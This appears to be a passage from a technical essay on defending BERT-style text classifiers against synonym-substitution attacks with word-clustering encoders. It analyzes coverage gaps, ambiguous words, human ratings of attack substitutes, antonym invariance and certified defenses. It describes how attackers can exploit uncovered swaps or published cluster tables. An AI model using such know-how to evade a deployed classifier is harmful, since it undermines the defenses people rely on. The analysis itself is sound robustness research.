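The hotel-review clusters {good, nice} and {decent, fine, adequate} cover three of the four swaps in the original chain, for a coverage of 75 percent. Suppose a second attacker uses a thesaurus that also contains "pleasant" and "acceptable". The encoder leaves these words unchanged because each is alone in its cluster.

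| Swap on the second attacker's list | Two clusters | All five hotel words together |
|---|---|---|
| good–nice | Covered | Covered |
| good–fine | Not covered | Covered |
| nice–pleasant | Not covered | Not covered |
| decent–adequate | Covered | Covered |
| adequate–acceptable | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coverage | 40% | 60% |

Even the single cluster, which covered all of the first attacker's swaps, misses two of these five. With two clusters, every hotel word except "decent" has an uncovered swap, so the second attacker can change the encoding of 1,600 of the 1,800 occurrences, compared with 550 for the first.

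High coverage can still leave most texts exposed. Suppose each word has eight substitutes and the clusters cover 95 percent of all swaps, with the gaps spread evenly. A word is safe only if all eight substitutes share its cluster, which happens with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66 percent. The chance that all the words in a 20-word review are safe is then about 0.03 percent.

If one word in 100 has a substitute that its cluster misses, and these words are spread randomly, 82 percent of 20-word reviews are completely safe, but only 8 percent of 250-word reviews are. For half of the 250-word reviews to be safe, at most about one word in 360 can have such a gap. Real gaps are probably concentrated in some words, so more reviews would be safe than in this calculation.

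A swap that the clusters don't cover won't necessarily flip the prediction, but the designer can rule out a flip only by checking every reachable encoding, which requires knowing which swaps the clusters miss.

WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings, two common sources of synonyms, overlap little. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* examines the words that TextFooler changed in AG's News articles and collects the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbors of each. On average, only 1.23 of the 30 were synonyms in WordNet, and another 1.55 were other forms of the same word. Clusters of only direct WordNet synonyms would therefore cover about 4 percent of the swaps available to an attacker using these neighbors.

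Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, provide evidence of the opposite gap. They attacked BERT on 1,000 AG's News articles with PWWS, which takes its substitutes from WordNet, and succeeded in 65 percent of cases. They then allowed only substitutes whose counter-fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's vector, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The success rate fell to 16 percent on AG's News and from 92 to 33 percent on Yelp reviews. Most of the attack's successes therefore relied on swaps between words that are far apart in the vector space, and an encoder that clusters nearby vectors would probably miss many of these swaps.

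### When the defender does not know the list

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that defenders cannot restrict which synonyms an attacker uses. Some attacks try up to 50 substitutes per word, others use BERT to find substitutes that fit the sentence, and others misspell words. Bouri and colleagues repeated the objection in June 2026, although they too define synonyms as nearest neighbors in a vector space.

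The objection is correct about what the guarantee leaves out, but a published list still lets anyone check which swaps it covers. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, changing "spend" to "expend" in "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" flips a BERT model's label from positive to negative. If the list shows that an encoder gives both words the same code, this swap cannot change the prediction, whatever attack method is used; otherwise, the designer can add the pair and retrain the classifier. It would still be a mistake to advertise such an encoder as robust to synonyms in general.

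Zeng and colleagues' method, RanMASK, needs no synonym list. It certified more than half of AG's News articles against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change to two. But successful attacks on an undefended BERT changed about seven of an article's 39 words on average with PWWS and about nine with TextFooler, so a certificate for five words would not cover a typical attack of either kind. An encoder that covered all the swaps in those attacks would stop them, however many words they changed.

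### Words with several meanings

A table with one entry per word ignores context. The word "fine" is mild praise in "The room was fine" and means a penalty in "We paid a fine", but the hotel encoder turns it into "decent" in both. This alone may do little harm, since the classifier trains on encoded texts and can learn what "decent" means after "paid a". The problem is worse if the attacker's thesaurus lists "penalty" as a synonym of "fine". To cover that swap, the encoder must put "penalty" in the same cluster as "fine" and "adequate", so a complaint about a penalty contains the same symbol as lukewarm praise.

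Attacks often exploit such double meanings. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for something. Only "commend" works in "I highly recommend it", but PWWS includes both as candidate replacements. In one news item, the attack changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analyzed a politician's blood.

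*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports how common this is. In 4,140 successful attacks on AG's News, PWWS replaced 26,600 words. Only 20.2 percent of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4 percent were synonyms of a different sense of that word. A program chose the sense of each word, so its errors affect these shares, but the gap is large.

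Many of a word's nearest neighbors in a vector space are only loosely related to it. The 30 neighbors of "private" include "confidential" and "personal" but also "soldier", "camera" and "deprived". On average, 27.22 of the 30 neighbors were not WordNet synonyms or antonyms of the original word, or other forms of it. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because WordNet leaves out many acceptable substitutes. For example, it has no entries for prepositions, so it doesn't list "regarding" as a synonym of "on".

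Counter-fitting removes most antonyms, and none appeared among the neighbors in this sample. A similarity threshold separated antonyms from correct synonyms almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.63 at separating correct synonyms from synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, so a stricter distance limit won't solve the problem of multiple meanings.

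Some opposites get through anyway. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) print ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on film reviews in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. In one, "impossible" became "conceivable". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. An encoder that made the classifier invariant to that swap would have to treat "beautifully" and "terribly" as the same word.

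### What readers make of the substitutes

The papers that introduced these attacks reported that the swaps were harmless, but later studies that tested more specific questions got less favorable results. Alzantot and colleagues found that people classified the altered texts correctly and judged them similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues state that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would choose.

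Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten online workers saw each original next to its altered version, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. A rating of 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got higher ratings partly because they asked whether two texts were similar, and long texts that differ in a few words look similar even if those words matter.

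The ratings are noisy, since on average only about half of the ten workers chose the most common answer. But other tests supported the same conclusion. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack in 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the genetic attack's. Workers asked to tell altered film reviews from real ones were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

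Hauser and colleagues had workers rate individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT. Two of these, BERT-Attack and BAE, choose substitutes from BERT's predictions of which words fit a position. For each attack, workers saw 100 word pairs on their own and 100 within a short stretch of text, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the swap preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, and the researchers then added an explanation and an example.

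| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated above 5, in context | Estimated share of attacks with only acceptable swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

Ratings for PWWS fell by more than a point when workers saw the context, which would be expected if its synonyms often belong to the wrong sense of the word. BAE got the lowest ratings even though it discards any swap that an automatic measure scores as changing the sentence's meaning too much.

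The last column comes from a simple calculation. If a share $q$ of swaps is acceptable and a share $p(i)$ of attacks changes $i$ words, the share of attacks in which every swap is acceptable is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, for example, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4 percent chance of making only acceptable swaps. Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks do not preserve meaning. The formula wrongly assumes that swaps are independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes it overestimate how many attacks preserve meaning.

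A text classifier, however, only has to get the label right, and a clumsy substitute can leave the correct label unchanged. The volunteers in the 2019 SEM experiments still labeled most attacked reviews correctly, so a change of meaning does not usually change the label. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic measures with human ratings, finds that most attacks produce unnatural language and do not properly preserve the original label.

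These studies weaken the criticism that encoders miss some of the swaps attacks make, because some of those swaps, such as TextFooler's "riveting" to "baffling", don't involve synonyms. But they strengthen the criticism that canonicalization loses distinctions between words, because an encoder that covers every swap an attack makes has to merge many words that people consider different. Hauser and colleagues remark that SEM works well but limits what the network can express.

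To exclude the bad swaps, Morris and colleagues also raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, a limit they chose using a separate survey of word pairs. They added a stricter limit on sentence similarity and a grammar checker. The average rating on IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 percent. On the other four datasets, the success rate fell from 87–95 percent to 5–15 percent.

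For vectors of length 1, the straight-line distance that SEM uses is easy to convert into cosine similarity:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v).$$

SEM's synonym lists are much stricter than TextFooler's. SEM's distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, close to the 0.9 that the survey supports, while TextFooler's limit corresponds to a distance of 1. But SEM's clusters can still join more distant words through chains. However, Hauser and colleagues point out that a cosine limit of 0.9 excludes many swaps that their workers accepted, so an encoder with that limit would not cover those synonyms.

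### Changes that should alter the answer

A classifier can be too stable as well as too sensitive. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes to images that alter the true class but not the answers of classifiers with certified robustness. The certificates covered these changes, so the classifiers provably kept their answers, but human labelers put the changed images in a different class.

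The proof that canonicalization is robust also implies such errors. If $x$ and $x'$ have the same encoding but different true labels, then $f(x) = f(x')$, so $f$ is wrong about at least one of them. Training cannot fix this. An attacker needs only the table of clusters to exploit it, because the table shows which words the classifier cannot distinguish.

The usual measures do not reveal the problem, because robust accuracy compares the prediction for every variant with the label of the original text. If an attacker changes "beautifully" to "terribly" and the classifier still predicts "positive", the prediction counts as correct. People would have to relabel the altered texts to show the error.

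*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured both kinds of error on tasks that compare two sentences. One attack replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the model changed its answer. The other replaced a single word with its WordNet antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer. In one example, the model had correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. When "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of them, the model still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92 to 98 percent.

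The table gives results in percent for BERT on the entailment task MNLI.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial training (A2T) | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonym swaps, as in SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced adversarial training | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |

SAFER's training made the model much less sensitive to synonyms, but also somewhat less sensitive to antonyms. The antonym attack's success rate rose more with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, from 55.9 to 67.2 percent. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A2T reduced errors on synonyms without increasing errors on antonyms, so the trade-off is avoidable.

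The antonym figures probably overstate the problem, because swapping in an antonym does not always change the correct answer. For example, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that some outdoor activity is a good idea, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". Even so, the ordinary model missed many real reversals without any robustness method applied.

Balanced adversarial training tries to reduce both errors. Let $x_s$ be a version of the text with synonyms swapped in and $x_a$ a version with an antonym, and let $d$ be the distance between the network's internal representations of two texts. The version in the table adds this penalty to the training objective:

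$$a\,d(x,x_s) + b\max\big(0,\ m-d(x,x_a)\big).$$

The first term pulls synonymous versions together, and the second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least $m$ from the original. This cut the antonym attack's success rate by 22 points, but the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as with SAFER's training.

The method cannot correct a bad encoder. If a word and its antonym share a cluster, the network receives identical inputs for $x$ and $x_a$, so their distance is always zero and the second term never shrinks. The error has to be fixed in the cluster table. Before training, a designer can at least check the clusters against a dictionary of antonyms and split any that contain a pair of opposites. That check would miss pairs such as "trial" and "penalty", which differ in meaning without being opposites.

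### Clusters for a single task

One possible fix is to build separate clusters for each task and keep words apart when merging them would reduce accuracy too much. This also helps when the choice between true synonyms affects the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying texts as modern or early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A topic classifier can safely merge the two words.

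An attacker cannot change the encoder's mapping here, because the table is still fixed when the classifier runs. But the borders between clusters now separate words that point to different labels, and swaps across those borders are the most useful to an attacker. Hauser and colleagues found that attacks tend to make such swaps. In AG's News, 67 percent of the words that TextFooler replaced had their highest relative frequency in the article's true category, compared with 25 percent of the substitutes.

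The substitutes were also rare. The median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the AG's News training texts, and the median substitute 18 times. On Yelp the figures were 4,240 and 19. A designer could cover many of these swaps with little loss of accuracy by merging each rare word with a common synonym. Attackers would then turn to more common substitutes, which would reduce the gain in robustness.

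### Base forms of inflected words

Many of the swaps that remain under strict limits only change a word's grammatical form. Morris and colleagues' stricter attack flipped BERT's label for a review that begins "Skip the film" by changing "film" to "films". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* explains that counter-fitted vectors tend to place forms of the same word closer together than true synonyms. A stricter distance limit therefore mostly leaves swaps such as "vote" to "voted". Grammar checkers do not reliably catch these swaps. In a test on 1,039 sentences with an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms each, one checker reported only 0.97 errors per sentence.

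Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections!*, handle this kind of change with an encoding that reduces each inflected word to its base form and adds the grammatical information back as a separate symbol, so "films" becomes "film" plus a symbol for the plural. They report that models fine-tuned with this encoding withstand attacks that change inflections and perform as well as before on ordinary text. The models also do better on dialects with different inflections, such as Colloquial Singapore English, without training on those dialects.

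An attacker can still change the encoder's output by changing "film" to "films", which adds or alters a grammatical symbol. The base form stays the same, which limits the damage, but the two-line proof does not apply. Dropping the symbols would restore the proof, but the encoder would then produce the same output for "the company expects a loss" and "the company expected a loss".

Clusters of words that share a base form should stay small, because the relation is mostly transitive. An exception is "found", which is both the past tense of "find" and the base form of "founded". A fixed table would have to put all three words in one cluster or leave a swap uncovered. If the encoder instead uses the surrounding words to determine which "found" is meant, an attacker may influence the result by changing those words.

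### Encoders that read context

An encoder that recognized word senses could give "fine" one code when it means a penalty and another when it means acceptable, so "penalty" and "adequate" could have different codes. Jones and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between using context and having a robust encoding, but they leave making such encoders stable to future work.

An encoder that uses context is hard to certify because the attacker also controls the context. Suppose the encoder maps "fine" to the code for "penalty" when the text contains "charged", and to the code for "acceptable" otherwise. If an attacker replaces "charged" with "billed" in "They charged us a fine", the code for "fine" changes too. This one swap changes two symbols, and in a long text it could change many more. Typo correctors are hard to certify for the same reason.

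One way to prevent this is to encode in two steps. The first step replaces unambiguous synonyms with a shared representative. If "charged" and "billed" are unambiguous, for example, both get the same one. The second step chooses the sense of "fine" using only these representatives, so swapping "charged" for "billed" doesn't change the second step's input.

For the proof to hold, the second step must ignore all ambiguous words and their synonyms. Otherwise, changing "fine" to "penalty" could alter the code of another ambiguous word. This restriction leaves little context to work with, since most common words have several senses. And if the encoder picks the wrong sense, a correct synonym still gets a different code. For example, if it treats "fine" as praise in "We got a fine at checkout," replacing the word with "penalty" changes the code.

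Sense-based clusters would also cover far fewer of the swaps that current attacks make. If they contained exactly the WordNet synonyms of the right sense, they would cover about a fifth of the PWWS swaps counted above. Most of the other swaps are poor substitutes that a careful attacker would avoid, but spammers may not mind slightly wrong grammar or word choice.

### Insertions, deletions and paraphrases

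Clustering single words does not cover edits that add or remove words. An attacker who changes "good" to "really good" adds a symbol to the encoded text, and the classifier may respond to it. Rewriting "The staff were kind" as "The staff could not have been kinder" changes the number of words and their roles, so no word-by-word table can make the two sentences match. Jones and colleagues say that inserted sentences and changes in sentence structure are harder to combine with robust encodings.

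The same gap affects every certificate that covers only substitutions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, note that inserting one word is enough to void such a certificate. Their method is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each word with probability $p$ and takes a vote over many shortened copies. Let $\mu_1$ be a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on the runner-up's. With high probability, the answer then stays the same under any combination of up to

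$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions and substitutions.

With $p = 0.9$, $r$ is at most 6, even when the vote is unanimous. At least half the emails in a spam dataset reached that maximum, although the classifier saw only about 23 of an email's 228 words at a time. Accuracy on unaltered emails was 97.8 percent, compared with 98.0 percent without the defense. On IMDB, the median text was certified for only two edits, and accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.3 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that film reviews suffer more because their label can depend on a single word, such as "not". The certificate requires the classifier to keep its answer even when someone inserts "not", which is another case of excessive invariance.

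Canonicalization and random deletion could be combined. If the encoder runs first, swaps within clusters do not change the text the vote is based on, so they do not count as edits. A certificate for six edits would then cover any number of swaps within clusters plus six other changes, which could include synonyms missing from the table. Huang and colleagues did not test this combination. The classifier still could not tell apart words in the same cluster, and six edits are too few to cover most paraphrases.
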